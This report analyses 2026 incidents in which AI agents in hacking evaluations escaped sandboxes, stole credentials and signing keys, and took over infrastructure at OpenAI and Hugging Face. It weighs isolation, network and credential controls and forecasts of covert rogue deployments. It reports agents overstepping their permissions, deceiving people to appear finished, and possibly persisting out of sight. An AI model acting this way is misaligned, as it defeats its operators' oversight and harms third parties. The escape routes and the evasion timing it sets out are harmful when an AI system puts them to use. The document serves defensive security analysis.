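Dividing three incidents by Anthropic's 141,006 runs gives a tiny rate that means little. BTW Media warns against the calculation because the runs differed in model, configuration, date and how much opportunity the agent had. Many of them may have had no open route. After finding a fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no more. This made the denominator about 3,400 times larger, mostly by adding records from many other kinds of work.

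In the wider search, an automated first stage looked for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it had flagged. Anthropic says it found no other case of similar or worse severity, which does not rule out milder ones. Claude would also not have reviewed any transcript that lacked obvious signs of internet access.

Most of these incidents were discovered because someone looked for them. Anthropic started its review only after OpenAI's disclosure, and neither of the two affected organisations it had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusion. AISI's monitoring did raise an alarm by itself, but it was general monitoring, not designed to watch agents, and the activity had been going on since 25 July. Incidents go uncounted when a company keeps poor records or doesn't disclose what it finds. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two disclosures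 in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern", though they don't rule one out either.

The known cases could also overstate the risk in ordinary use, because the agents were instructed to attack something and ran without the filters that public products have. Anthropic says the filters on its released models would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July, and it thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Its own simulations give some reason to doubt this, since Mythos 5 tried to leave its sandbox 59% of the time on ordinary software and data tasks. But Anthropic designed those tasks to be impossible within the sandbox, and it doesn't know how often real users assign tasks like that.

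## Which restrictions held, and how often they are applied

Several barriers stopped OpenAI's agents in July 2026. In most cases OpenAI describes, the agents then reached the same goal by another route, leaving the original barrier intact. How well a restriction works therefore depends partly on which other routes the operator has left open.

### Attempts that failed in July

The clearest failures in OpenAI's technical report are these:

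| Attempt | What stopped it | Another route |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July: reach outside addresses through the rebuilt Artifactory | the server rejected the requests | a different zero-day, within two days |
| 9 July: reach the internet from a virtual machine on which the agent had root | OpenAI's outbound network controls | the same agent went through Artifactory |
| from 9 July: regain administrator rights on Artifactory | probably the repairs of 5–6 July | a new zero-day on 13 July |
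| 11–13 July: read a Hugging Face cluster's secrets with a machine's credentials | Kubernetes permissions | other agents used more powerful credentials |
| 19 July: attach a copy of a machine's disk to a new container | OpenAI doesn't say | a second container, shortly afterwards |

This list probably makes the restrictions look weaker than they were. OpenAI mentions "a variety of other unsuccessful exploitation activities" without describing them, and incident reports are more likely to include a failed attempt if the agent later succeeded.

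Some of the delays were also long enough to be useful. The repaired Artifactory server kept agents from gaining administrator rights for just over a week, from 6 July to 13 July. That gives a security team time to act, but only if the team knows that agents are still trying. The server kept agents off the internet for less than two days, and OpenAI had suspended its hacking evaluations for part of that time.

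The best example of least privilege working involved GPT-5.6 Sol. One of its agents ran code on a Hugging Face worker and obtained temporary credentials for the machine the worker ran on, which let it read information about that machine and its own group of containers. Kubernetes denied its requests for the cluster's secrets and for a wider list of what the cluster contained, and OpenAI doesn't report that this agent got any further.

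Agents running on the internal model still read cluster secrets, using the credentials of programs with more rights. One of these credentials belonged to a connector that several clusters shared. According to noze's summary of Hugging Face's timeline, someone had mistakenly put the connector's account in the Kubernetes group with unlimited rights, so stealing the credential made the agents administrators of several clusters. If that is right, they had full level 4 access there, not the read-only access OpenAI described. The permission checks worked as designed in both cases, but they stopped only the GPT-5.6 agent, because its credential was narrow and the connector's was not.

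Modal says its isolation also held. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face revised its account to clarify that the agents had not compromised Modal's infrastructure. But OpenAI doesn't describe any attempt to break out of the Modal customer's container, and the agents had little reason to try because they already had root and an open internet connection inside it. The case is therefore weak evidence that Modal's isolation would have withstood an attack.

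Hugging Face's published software also seems to have been unharmed. noze says Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised code changes, but OpenAI describes a modified private repository and a draft change on a branch that someone later deleted. Both statements could be true if the review covered only the code that remained afterwards.

Hugging Face's security team seems to have ended the intrusion by cutting network access. noze dates the last recorded action to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the cutoff.

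### Thousands of failed actions

According to Forlini, Hugging Face says that most of the roughly 17,600 actions it reconstructed "failed" and "went nowhere". That count doesn't measure how often a restriction worked, because an action can fail when a permission check blocks it, when the agent guesses a wrong address, or when the agent's script has a bug.

The agents also needed few successes. They got from an internet connection to Hugging Face's internal network by gaining access seven times. Even if those were the only successes in 17,600 actions, a failure rate of 99.96%, the company would still have lost private code and production credentials.

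The agents lost little time to each failure. The actions took place over about 108 hours, an average of one every 22 seconds, and on 11 July they averaged one every 11 seconds. Hugging Face, quoted by Forlini, says that agents increase "the speed at which failed paths can be replaced".

The refusals were potentially much more valuable as warnings to defenders than as obstacles to the attack. If 8,800 actions failed, and each had an independent 0.1% chance of alerting someone who would stop the attack, the chance of nobody stopping it would be about 1 in 6,700. According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools produced warnings, but the company didn't connect them or rank them as serious enough while the attack was under way.

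The agents' own restraint prevented some damage. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote Hugging Face's timeline, told Forlini that the agents issued every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates it. He thinks they were exploring what they could do. If so, the lack of destruction is no evidence that limits on their permissions would have prevented it.

### Isolation stronger than a container

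A plain container shares the host's kernel, so one exploitable flaw in that kernel can give the agent root on the host. Stronger sandboxes put another layer between the agent and that kernel.

One option is a user-space kernel such as Google's gVisor. It runs as an ordinary program, handles the sandboxed programs' requests itself, and makes only a limited set of requests to the real kernel. An agent that takes over gVisor controls a process with few rights, so it generally needs to exploit a second flaw to reach the host.

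Amazon's Firecracker creates small virtual machines. An agent that takes over the kernel inside one still needs another flaw to reach the host, either in the hypervisor or in one of the few devices Firecracker simulates. QEMU, which an OpenAI model broke out of in the Trail of Bits test, can simulate far more devices. Kata Containers runs containers inside small virtual machines and lets operators keep using their container tools.

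| Sandbox | What the agent's programs deal with directly | What an agent with root inside it typically needs to reach the host |
|---|---|---|
| Plain container | the host's kernel | a kernel flaw or a bad setting |
| User-space kernel | a substitute kernel with few rights | a flaw in the substitute, then usually another in the host's kernel |
| Small virtual machine | its own kernel | a flaw in the hypervisor or in one of a few simulated devices |
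| Separate, disconnected computer | its own kernel and hardware | a person or device that carries something across |

Suppliers of these tools broadly agree that containers are too weak for agents that run code. In *How to sandbox AI agents in 2026*, a guide from the hosting company Northflank, Emeni calls standard Docker containers insufficient for untrusted AI workloads. The chipmaker NVIDIA recommends a virtual machine where possible, so that the sandbox and the host don't share a kernel. Janet Kuo, quoted in Superuser, a publication of the foundation behind Kata Containers, says agents need strict sandboxing if they run generated code, execute shell commands or use the network. She thinks an agent that only summarises text may be fine in an ordinary container.

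These companies and projects have a vested interest in the advice, but the test results support it. Claude Mythos Preview solved all 18 of SandboxEscapeBench's container tasks at least once. Official UK guidance treats a hypervisor as the minimum barrier for strong isolation, and the Trail of Bits test suggests that a hypervisor alone may not be enough.

Anthropic's guide to deploying its agents describes a trade-off between security strength, performance and operational complexity. A separate kernel for each sandbox strengthens isolation but uses memory and takes time to start. This matters to a company that starts tens of thousands of sandboxes, but hardly at all to someone running one agent on a laptop.

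And a stronger sandbox does nothing about the services that the agent may use from inside it. Let *h* be the chance that the agent can break through to the host, and *s* the chance that it can get out through a permitted service. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one route works is

1 − (1 − *h*)(1 − *s*)

With *h* at 10% and *s* at 50%, this is 55%. A sandbox ten times as strong, with *h* at 1%, lowers it only to 50.5%. Keeping *h* at 10% and improving the service until *s* is 10% lowers it to 19%. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI was in a similar position in July, when Artifactory was the easier way out. Small virtual machines alone would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

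### Networks and credentials

A network restriction is most useful when the operator enforces it outside the machine it restricts. That is presumably why OpenAI's controls stopped the agent of 9 July at first, even though it had root on its virtual machine and could have changed any firewall there.

The NCSC published interim advice on agents on 20 August, after several of the summer's incidents. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the advice recommends denying network access by default where possible and allowing only the connections an agent requires. If a list of permitted addresses is too crude, the operator can use a proxy, a program that relays the agent's requests and can hold unusual ones until a person approves them. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* adds that operators should separate the agent's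 execution from its supporting infrastructure where they can. Artifactory illustrates why, since agents from many supposedly isolated containers could all reach it.

Turner reports that the NCSC grades network limits on a four-level scale, from unrestricted access at the bottom to no external network and a locally run model at the top. A similar scale for computing runs from an agent that shares a machine with other work, without isolation, to one on dedicated hardware.

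An operator can do well on one scale and badly on the other. In AISI's July test, the virtual machine gave outsiders no protection, because the agents had an open internet connection.

For especially risky work, the NCSC regards an isolated, disconnected environment with tools and information downloaded in advance as the most robust choice. Most customers of AI companies can't fully disconnect their agents, because the agents need to reach the provider's servers. Full disconnection is practical mainly for the companies that own the models and for anyone running an open-weight model on local hardware.

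The NCSC recommends giving each agent a unique identity, only the permissions its task requires, and credentials with the shortest workable lifetime. In July, the rebuilt Artifactory issued tokens valid for a year to agents that had not logged in (OpenAI). A one-hour token would have been of little use to an agent that found it on the message board the next day.

Short token lifetimes don't help much if an agent steals the key that signs the tokens, because it can then make new ones. Agents did this at both OpenAI and Hugging Face. At OpenAI, they stole a signing key on 13 July and other agents used it on 19 July, so replacing the key every day would have prevented that reuse. noze reports that Hugging Face kept one of its signing keys among secrets that agents could read from the cluster.

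A credential's scope matters as much as its lifetime. According to noze, a network key intended for automated software jobs let agents reach 181 devices on Hugging Face's internal network. Such a job might need to reach only two or three of them.

A proxy can also add a credential to an agent's request so that the agent never sees it. Both the NCSC and NVIDIA recommend this. The agent can still use whatever access the credential gives, but it can't copy the credential and share it with other agents. In July, one agent put 14 Hugging Face credentials in a note for hundreds of other agents, but it had found them in public, where OpenAI's proxy could not have hidden them.

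NVIDIA also wants a person to approve each action that would otherwise break the isolation rules, and considers it inadequate to approve an action once for all later uses. Approving each action is safer, but a person who has to approve a hundred similar requests in a day may stop reading them.

### OpenAI's redesign

As emergency measures on 20 July, OpenAI required every workload in the affected research environment to run in a small virtual machine and at first denied all outbound connections. It blocked access to the Artifactory server and later removed it from the environment. It also prevented the creation of internet-facing load balancers, which agents had made the day before.

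The longer-term design, which OpenAI described in August, restores some of the access. High-risk workloads may not reach the internet directly or through another service, except through one that supplies cached web content for specific jobs. OpenAI may allow other research workloads to fetch live pages, case by case. Two separate layers of network controls, one around each sandbox and one around the cluster, enforce the limits. OpenAI says neither a workload nor a compromised service should be able to change its own boundaries.

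The most important part is probably the plan for supporting services, which OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing. The kernel exploit of 19 July gave agents root on the machine beneath an Artifactory container. Running Artifactory in a small virtual machine might have stopped it, but running the agents' own code in one would not have, because the exploit did not start in an agent's ordinary sandbox.

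The cached web service could become a new weak point because, like WebCache before it, it is a shared service between agents and the internet. In May, agents used WebCache to write to Hugging Face and set up a relay. A service that only returns stored copies of pages would be much harder to misuse in this way than one that sends requests for an agent. OpenAI distinguishes cached from live access, which suggests that it intends the new service to return only stored copies, but it doesn't describe the service in enough detail to be sure.

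OpenAI is also changing its response to alarms. It expects staff to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that a serious warning is false. The warning on 27 June was genuine, so under this rule responders should have stopped the run.

All of this comes from OpenAI's own account, and much of it was unfinished in August. Under "Changes made" headings, OpenAI says it "is developing" tools to test its defences and to shut evaluations down quickly. A description of a design also can't show how well the design works against agents. OpenAI seems to accept this, since it plans to have its own models attack its research environments regularly. It says gaps often appear through human error or several seemingly unrelated changes, so one successful inspection isn't enough.

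An easier precaution in the NCSC's advice is to run early experiments during office hours, when more people can watch. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June and 19 July came on a Saturday and a Sunday, and the busiest day of the attack on Hugging Face was also a Saturday. That may be a coincidence, but an operator who leaves agents running all weekend needs someone on duty with the authority to stop them.

### The cost in usefulness

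OpenAI gives no figure for how much work its agents can no longer do, but the tasks that needed browsing or package installation before the incident still exist.

An operator can recover some of this by downloading packages in advance. But if a task needs 20 packages and each has an independent 99% chance of being in the local store, 18% of such tasks will lack at least one package. At 99.9%, the share falls to 2%. Stocking the store that well is feasible for routine programming but much harder for research, where nobody knows in advance which packages an agent will need.

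OpenAI found that, during training, the models involved in the incident probed their surroundings especially often when expected tools or internet access were unavailable or faulty. In the notation above, cutting off a service lowers *s*, but it may also increase the number of attempts on whatever remains. That makes it more important to give agents a way to quit impossible tasks, as Anthropic did in its reruns.

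A second model can take over part of the approval work, leaving less for the user. In OpenAI's coding product, Codex, an optional "auto-review" mode has another model check actions that need elevated permissions and either block risky ones or ask the user about them. In OpenAI's own preliminary experiments on runs from the July incident, this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI doesn't say how many harmless actions the model would have held up, and whether users leave the mode on depends on that number.

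Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, told Axios that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle" because the agents will be much more capable in six months (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*). She expects them to try their hardest to find holes if they have the same motives as the July agents. She wants common standards and research on training models that aren't motivated to cheat.

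Cotra's argument is persuasive for software barriers, since a more capable model can find flaws that its predecessor missed. It applies less to removing a connection or credential, because even a more capable model can't exploit a service that isn't there. But each removal makes the agent less useful, so operators under commercial pressure will tend to prefer the software barriers she expects to fail.

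### What operators had in place

The summer's incidents show roughly which restrictions a few operators were using beforehand. OpenAI, Hugging Face, AISI, and Anthropic with its partner Irregular had each applied some restrictions and missed at least one that mattered. At Hugging Face, for example, workers could reach the cloud service that supplies each machine's credentials, and noze says the company blocked this access across the whole cluster only after the attack.

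These organisations all have more expertise in AI or security than a typical company that gives an agent access to its email and files, so most such companies probably do no better. But these cases are on record because something went wrong, so they can't show what share of deployed agents have more access than they need.

Measuring that share would require comparing the permissions each agent holds with the ones it uses. If an agent holds 40 permissions and has used six in three months, its operator could probably remove most of the other 34, though a few might be needed for an annual task.

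The comparison also has to include permissions that an agent can acquire indirectly, because counting only the rights an operator assigned by name gives too low a figure. A list of administrators at Hugging Face might have included the connector's account, but it would have omitted the workers that could read the connector's credential.

Surveys that ask operators what access their agents have are cheaper, but they only measure what operators believe. If asked in June, Anthropic would presumably have said that the agents in its hacking exercises had no internet access, when in fact they did.

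## How quickly limited access becomes control of infrastructure

An operator who has left an opening can still limit the damage by closing it before an agent gets far. The time available depends on how long agents take to find a first way out, how long they then need to gain administrator rights, and how long they keep those rights before someone revokes them. OpenAI published enough timestamps to calculate all three intervals for the summer of 2026.

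### From a first opening to administrator rights

The times below are in UTC and come from OpenAI. The company gives the last duration itself, and the others follow by subtraction.

| What the agents gained | Start | End | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| an outside connection | first file left on the package server Artifactory, 20 April, 07:59 | 26 May, 18:24 | 36 days |
| a new outside connection | rebuilt Artifactory online, 6 July, 01:16 | 8 July, 00:06 | about 47 hours |
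| administrator rights on Artifactory | outside connection, 26 May, 18:24 | 26 June, 20:15 | 31 days |
| administrator rights on the rebuilt Artifactory | new outside connection, 8 July, 00:06 | 13 July, 08:46 | 5 days 9 hours |
| administrative access across Hugging Face clusters | first command on one worker, 11 July, 16:07 | early on 12 July | under 13 hours |

The 31 days are probably much longer than the time any agent spent trying to become administrator. OpenAI records only scattered steps for most of that month. On 12 June agents reached an internal interface of the server, and on 17 June they exchanged messages on a second server. At 06:32 on 26 June they began explicitly sharing a method for making the server send requests, and less than 14 hours later they had an administrator token. OpenAI doesn't say when the hacking evaluation involved began, so the serious effort may have taken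 hours or weeks.

The starting point is also debatable. OpenAI dates the first outside connection through Artifactory to 26 May and the first request to an arbitrary address to 4 June. Counting from 4 June shortens the interval to 22 days.

The 47 hours include a lot of idle time. OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations only on 7 July, so those agents had at most about 24 hours before one of them got out. But many agents were searching at once. If 1,000 of them searched for all 24 hours, they did as much searching as one agent would do in nearly three years.

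At Hugging Face, OpenAI starts the clock when an agent first ran a command on a worker. Agents had already obtained credentials from a worker more than 11 hours earlier, and counting from then roughly doubles the interval. (The access they ended up with was also patchier than "administrative access across clusters" suggests.)

The type of weakness seems to explain much of the difference in speed. To become administrators of Artifactory, agents had to find a new flaw each time, which took days or weeks. Inside Hugging Face, they gained higher privileges within hours by using existing credentials and excessive permissions. On 19 July, inside OpenAI, they went from stealing tokens to running a privileged container in under two hours, using a public exploit and a signing key that earlier agents had stolen. An operator who has removed stray credentials can probably expect more time than Hugging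 Face had, but five cases on a handful of systems are too few to show how much more.

### Why these times aren't averages

The table contains only attempts that succeeded. One of GPT-5.6 Sol's agents also ran code on a Hugging Face worker, but Kubernetes denied it wider access. That agent never became cluster administrator, so it has no completion time to list, and an average of the times in the table excludes every agent like it.

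Suppose ten companies run the same agents on the same kind of system for 30 days, and agents escape at only one company, on day 2. The average time to escape, counting only the successes, is two days. But the ten companies were exposed for a total of 272 days, two at the company where agents escaped and 30 at each of the other nine. If the chance of an escape is the same every day, the best estimate is one escape per 272 days of operation. If some of the companies have no hole that the agents can use, their agents will never escape.

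The number of agents matters for a similar reason. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the message board in July. If one agent working alone would need 100 days on average to find a way out, again with a constant chance of success, the first of 1,200 independent agents would find one after about two hours on average. The agents in July shared their discoveries, so this calculation doesn't describe them exactly. But the fastest agent's time in a large group is a poor guide to how long a typical agent would take, or how long it would take any agent at a company that runs only three.

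The drop from 31 days to 5 days to 13 hours doesn't establish a trend, because the targets were different and the later agents could build on what earlier ones had learned. The times do show how fast agents have already moved. At Hugging Face, agents needed less than 13 hours to spread beyond one machine, so a security team that takes a day to respond can't assume that an intruder will still be confined to one.

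### How long the agents kept what they gained

| Foothold | Gained | What ended it | Lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| outside connection through the first Artifactory | 26 May | the server failed under the agents' own traffic | 39 days |
| administrator rights on the first Artifactory | 26 June | the same failure, after which responders took it offline | 8 days |
| outside connection through the rebuilt Artifactory | 8 July | OpenAI blocked access to the server | 12 days |
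| ability to forge administrator credentials for it | 13 July | the same block and other emergency measures | about 7 days |
| commands on Hugging Face's workers | 11 July | Hugging Face cut off network access | about 46 hours |
| root on a machine in OpenAI's research cluster | 19 July, 15:59 | responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 | at least 1 hour 38 minutes |

These durations are also approximate, because agents didn't use every foothold continuously and OpenAI doesn't say exactly when each one stopped working. In one case with exact times, an agent created an administrator account on Artifactory at 16:48 on 19 July, and responders deleted it about eight hours later, at 00:55 the next morning.

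Agents kept an unauthorised connection for weeks, but they kept their most powerful access inside OpenAI for only hours. Ajeya Cotra, one of the two METR researchers who investigated the July attack, thinks the agents of 19 July were caught quickly because they were "really loud" once they had administrator access. She said this in an interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, and noted that METR had not investigated that day's events. OpenAI's times suggest the agents were conspicuous earlier, since the alert came at 12:03, more than four hours before they started their privileged container in the cluster. They still had time to get that access because OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin stopping them.

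OpenAI's new targets would leave agents much less time. OpenAI wants its system for monitoring models' reasoning to notify staff within 30 minutes, and its new pause rule gives them another 30. The alert on 19 July came from a different tool, but a pause even an hour later would have stopped the agents 100 minutes before they read OpenAI's stored secrets and nearly three hours before they gained root on the machine. OpenAI is also building software to end an evaluation automatically if the people it pages don't respond.

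Removing agents from a machine may not remove everything they gained. The signing key stolen on 13 July still worked six days later. At Hugging Face, according to a passage that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel quoted to Cotra, agents had built a "self-respawning fleet across 11 nodes", so deleting individual containers would not have stopped them. Patel says Hugging Face had to wipe and rebuild one of its main clusters. An operator therefore has to count the time until every stolen credential and leftover program has stopped working, which can be much longer than the time to the first response.

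### What administrator rights don't provide

In July, agents gained administrator rights several times, but OpenAI doesn't report that they ran a copy of a model on any machine they had taken over. Controlling computing power requires several things besides administrator rights.

An agent can run its model only on machines with suitable hardware. The 41 Hugging Face workers prepared datasets for display, which doesn't normally require the graphics processors (GPUs) that a large model needs. An agent could use such machines to store files, relay traffic or attack other systems, but it would have to run its model somewhere else.

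The agent also needs model weights or access to a model someone else runs. Outside an AI company, it can download an open-weight model, and these are becoming better substitutes for commercial ones. AISI found that the open-weight models it tested in 2026 trailed the leading closed models in hacking skill by less than the 6–10 months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

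Inside an AI company, an agent can get both at once. Staff start models on the company's GPUs every day, so an agent with an employee's credentials might be able to do the same without copying any weights. Cotra considers this the main reason to worry about deployments inside the companies. The right to start a model doesn't fit neatly into the six levels of access used so far, because an ordinary researcher may have it without administering anything, and the administrator of a package server may not have it. If an operator withholds root from an agent but lets it launch jobs on a GPU cluster, the agent still has the more important permission.

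The copies then have to keep running after the original task ends. OpenAI's agents had limited budgets, and each one stopped running when it submitted an answer. Cotra says the agents METR studied didn't have permission to start new agents with their own budgets, but she thinks they probably would have done so if one of them had found an easy way.

Finally, the owner has to fail to notice the copies or fail to remove them. If the owner has a 1% chance of discovering a set of copies on any given day, the copies have about a 16% chance of lasting six months. With a 5% daily chance of discovery, that falls to about 1 in 10,000. The daily chance of discovery depends partly on how much computing the copies use. A hundred extra agents would be easy to miss at a company that starts 20,000 for a single evaluation, but copies that used half of the company's GPUs would delay everybody else's work within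 hours.

OpenAI's clean-up suggests that a company can lose track even of models it started itself. By 23 July staff had reported that all work involving the main model's family had stopped, but on 29 July they found another version from that family still running with little traffic. Nothing suggests that an agent had started or hidden it. But OpenAI was on high alert and still took six more days to find one of its own models, so a small unauthorised deployment could presumably last at least as long.

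### How fast hacking skill is growing

AISI tracks models' hacking skill with self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses. It measures the length of each exercise by the time a human expert would need, and reports the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, using models released since late 2024. Leaving out any single model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. In May it reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends, and said it was unclear whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

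AISI can't easily answer that question with the same tasks, because the two models nearly reached the maximum score. The longest task takes an expert about 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time within AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and the sixth every time without the limit. AISI had timed human experts on only a few of the six, so the length of the longest tasks is uncertain.

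Other estimates are similar. AISI calculates from METR's data that the length of software tasks models can complete, also at 80% reliability, doubled every 4.2 months over roughly the same period. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study that Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, conducted with ten professional security experts. Lyptus found that the length of hacking tasks models can complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, compared with every 9.8 months since 2019. At the 50% success rate it used, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex could do tasks that take an expert about three hours.

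At these doubling times, the tasks a model can manage become 1.7 to 2.7 times as long in six months. Whether that is enough for a model to take over part of a company's computing power depends on how far short of this it is at the start. If the takeover were equivalent to a 100-hour task and the best model could manage 20 hours, the model would need 2.3 doublings, which would take about 11 months at AISI's February rate and 19 months at its November rate. But nobody has measured how long a task the takeover would be.

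If the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles, the time they take to gain administrator rights doesn't necessarily halve. A model that can do longer tasks may break into systems it previously couldn't, without getting faster at entering the others. AISI's exercises also don't measure how agents perform against a security team that is trying to remove them.

### METR's assessment from before the July attack

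METR studied the question more directly in its first Frontier Risk Report, which examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, along with non-public information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, one running without human knowledge or permission. It also concludes that the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

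METR judged the agents' ability using benchmarks, information from the companies and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own systems. The agents could complete software projects that take a human expert days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do, which are the skills a deployment would need to survive. METR also found that the companies' monitoring varied in quality but would have been very hard for the models of the time to defeat.

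The evidence on motive was more mixed. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to look as if they had finished. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. An agent might still start a rogue deployment for a short-term reason, such as needing more computing power to finish a task.

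METR expected more robust deployments to become much more plausible in the coming months. The July attack fits METR's assessment fairly well. Agents cooperated on a far larger scale than their operator knew, but once OpenAI investigated seriously on 19 and 20 July, it removed most of their access within a day. However, METR's reassurance applies to a company that is actively investigating, and OpenAI had let the run continue after its 27 June alert.

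### Cotra's forecast

In late August 2026, soon after METR published its investigation, Cotra told Dwarkesh Podcast that the most advanced agents were "quite likely" to be able to establish a covert, persistent rogue deployment inside an AI company within six months (by the end of February 2027), "unless there's a dramatic improvement in the security posture". She said this might already be possible, but that she lacked the expertise and the inside view of the companies' security to be sure.

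Cotra thinks future agents with aims like those of the July agents would have a strong reason to start a rogue deployment, even if their only goal was to pass a test. The July agents collected credentials, machines and information that might be useful to many of their projects, often before they had a specific use for them. She argues that a rogue deployment would have given them extra agents with no budget limit, working full time on ways to cheat, which would have been more useful than almost anything they collected.

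She argues that the July agents' carelessness about being seen may not last. They thought a lot about the automatic scorer and very little about people, apparently because they had read that a scorer would check their work. She thinks that if they had read that people would check it, they might have tried as hard to avoid human attention. In her view, they might need no new ability to do this, because these models can already reason well about people in conversation.

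According to Cotra, as companies hand more research over to agents, staff will find it harder to notice a few hundred agents that nobody started. The people investigating a suspicious event will also rely on AI models to read the records, as METR did, and may mistake a misleading answer for an ordinary error.

Researchers also lack a good upper limit on what the models can do. Cotra points out that tests tend to contain tasks the best models already solve and tasks that are impossible, and neither kind shows how close a model is to a new ability. Patel adds that the public sees the best models late. He says that when they spoke, the developer of the strongest available model had been using it internally since February, about six months earlier.

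Cotra worries more about what might follow. A hidden deployment could bring each new model into the group, interfere with its training data and weaken the company's security, while the company and eventually governments came to depend on the same systems. Her six-month forecast covers only the first step. Some readers thought it covered all of them, and objected that the obvious ways for AI to seize power, such as robots or biological weapons, wouldn't be ready by then. That may be true, but the forecast doesn't depend on it.

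### Replies to the forecast

The most convincing objection to the forecast is that companies can change the conditions it depends on. One reader asked why OpenAI had not run its tests on machines with no connection to the internet or to each other. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in September that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If companies adopt those methods quickly, a more capable agent in February could have less opportunity than a weaker one had in July.

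This reply is strong for hacking tests, which a company can isolate with some effort. It is weaker for agents that do the company's research, because they need access to its code and often its GPUs. Cotra expects companies to keep cutting corners because they are developing AI so fast. But her forecast is conditional on security, so the disagreement is mainly about whether companies will improve it enough in six months.

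Another reply is that the July agents were trying to complete a task, and that calling them "rogue" suggests an ambition they didn't have. METR's finding that agents had not taken egregious steps to gain long-term power supports this, and is a good reason to think that many agents able to start a hidden deployment would never do so. This is compatible with Cotra's forecast, which is about what agents will be able to do. She too thinks the motive could come from an impossible test.

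Patel thinks AI systems may not greatly accelerate AI research until the 2030s, which would give people years to find a hidden deployment before it mattered much. Cotra accepts that more time means more chances to notice it, but she doubts this would be decisive, because the deployment could wait while newer models made it harder to remove. If the chance of discovery were a constant 1% a day, a deployment would have only about a 2.5% chance of going undiscovered for a year, so her argument holds only if the daily chance is very low or falls as the models improve.

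Conversely, Patel also wondered whether the July agents could already have set up a lasting deployment outside OpenAI, since many computers are probably no better protected than Hugging Face's. That is plausible for a small open-weight model on a neglected server with a GPU. This differs from Cotra's claim because such a deployment would be weaker than the companies' own models and could not use their GPUs.

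The July record supports Cotra's view of how agents gain access better than her view of how they might keep it. Agents repeatedly gained powerful rights, sometimes within hours. But they are not known to have held administrator rights for longer than about eight days, and they lost them after their own traffic crashed the server. For her forecast to come true, agents would have to improve most at what METR found them worst at, or companies would have to keep missing obvious signs.

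### What would count as evidence

Since the forecast is about capability, the best evidence would come from a controlled test. A company could build a realistic copy of its research environment, instruct an agent to start a deployment there and keep it running, and have a security team look for it. If agents usually kept the deployment running for several weeks, that would largely confirm the forecast, even if no real deployment were ever discovered. If they failed in all of 60 independent runs, their true success rate would probably be below 5%. AISI's simulated networks have so far lacked the active security team this test would need.

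A real case would be even stronger evidence. The clearest would be a group of agents that no employee had started, which ran on a company's GPUs for weeks and survived the first attempt to remove it. A group that ran for an hour before an alarm stopped it would confirm only what METR already considered plausible in the spring. An intermediate warning sign would be agents with cluster-administrator rights starting new copies of a model. OpenAI doesn't report that this happened on 19 July.

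Evidence against the forecast is harder to get, because a successful covert deployment would look the same from outside as no deployment. To use invented figures, suppose there is a 20% chance that a company has one. If nobody looks for it, and the company would discover it by accident 10% of the time, hearing nothing lowers the chance to about 18%. If the company compares every running model with a record of who started it, and this would expose a hidden deployment 70% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 7%. A lack of reports by the end of February 2027 would therefore be weak evidence against the forecast unless companies had also carried out such audits and let outsiders check them.

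Cotra's forecast is also hard to test because she made an exception for companies greatly improving their security. If they do so and agents then fail, the forecast will not have been wrong. For a fair test, a company would have to run the same new model against both its August 2026 security and its current security. If the model failed against the old defences, that would count clearly against her. If it succeeded against the old defences but failed against the new ones, the result would support both her and those who say that known methods are enough.
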